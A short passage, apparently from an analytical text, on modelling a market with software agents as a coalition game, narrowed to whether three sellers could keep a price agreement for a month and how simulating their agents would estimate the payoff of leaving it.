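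The market is a real coalition game because the agents have choices and interests, but the basic model fails on most of the other questions. The model becomes more useful if the analyst narrows the problem, for example to whether three sellers of one part could keep a price agreement for a month. The players are then the three owners, however many copies of their agents they run. Each owner is either in the agreement or out of it, even if its agents serve many buyers.

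The sellers still affect each other. A seller that leaves the agreement may earn a lot if the other two keep their prices high, but little if they lower them. The analyst can estimate how likely each response is by running the three sellers' agents together many times, but only if the owners give access to the agents. Without that access, the analyst can calculate the profit from leaving under each response, but can't estimate how likely each one is.
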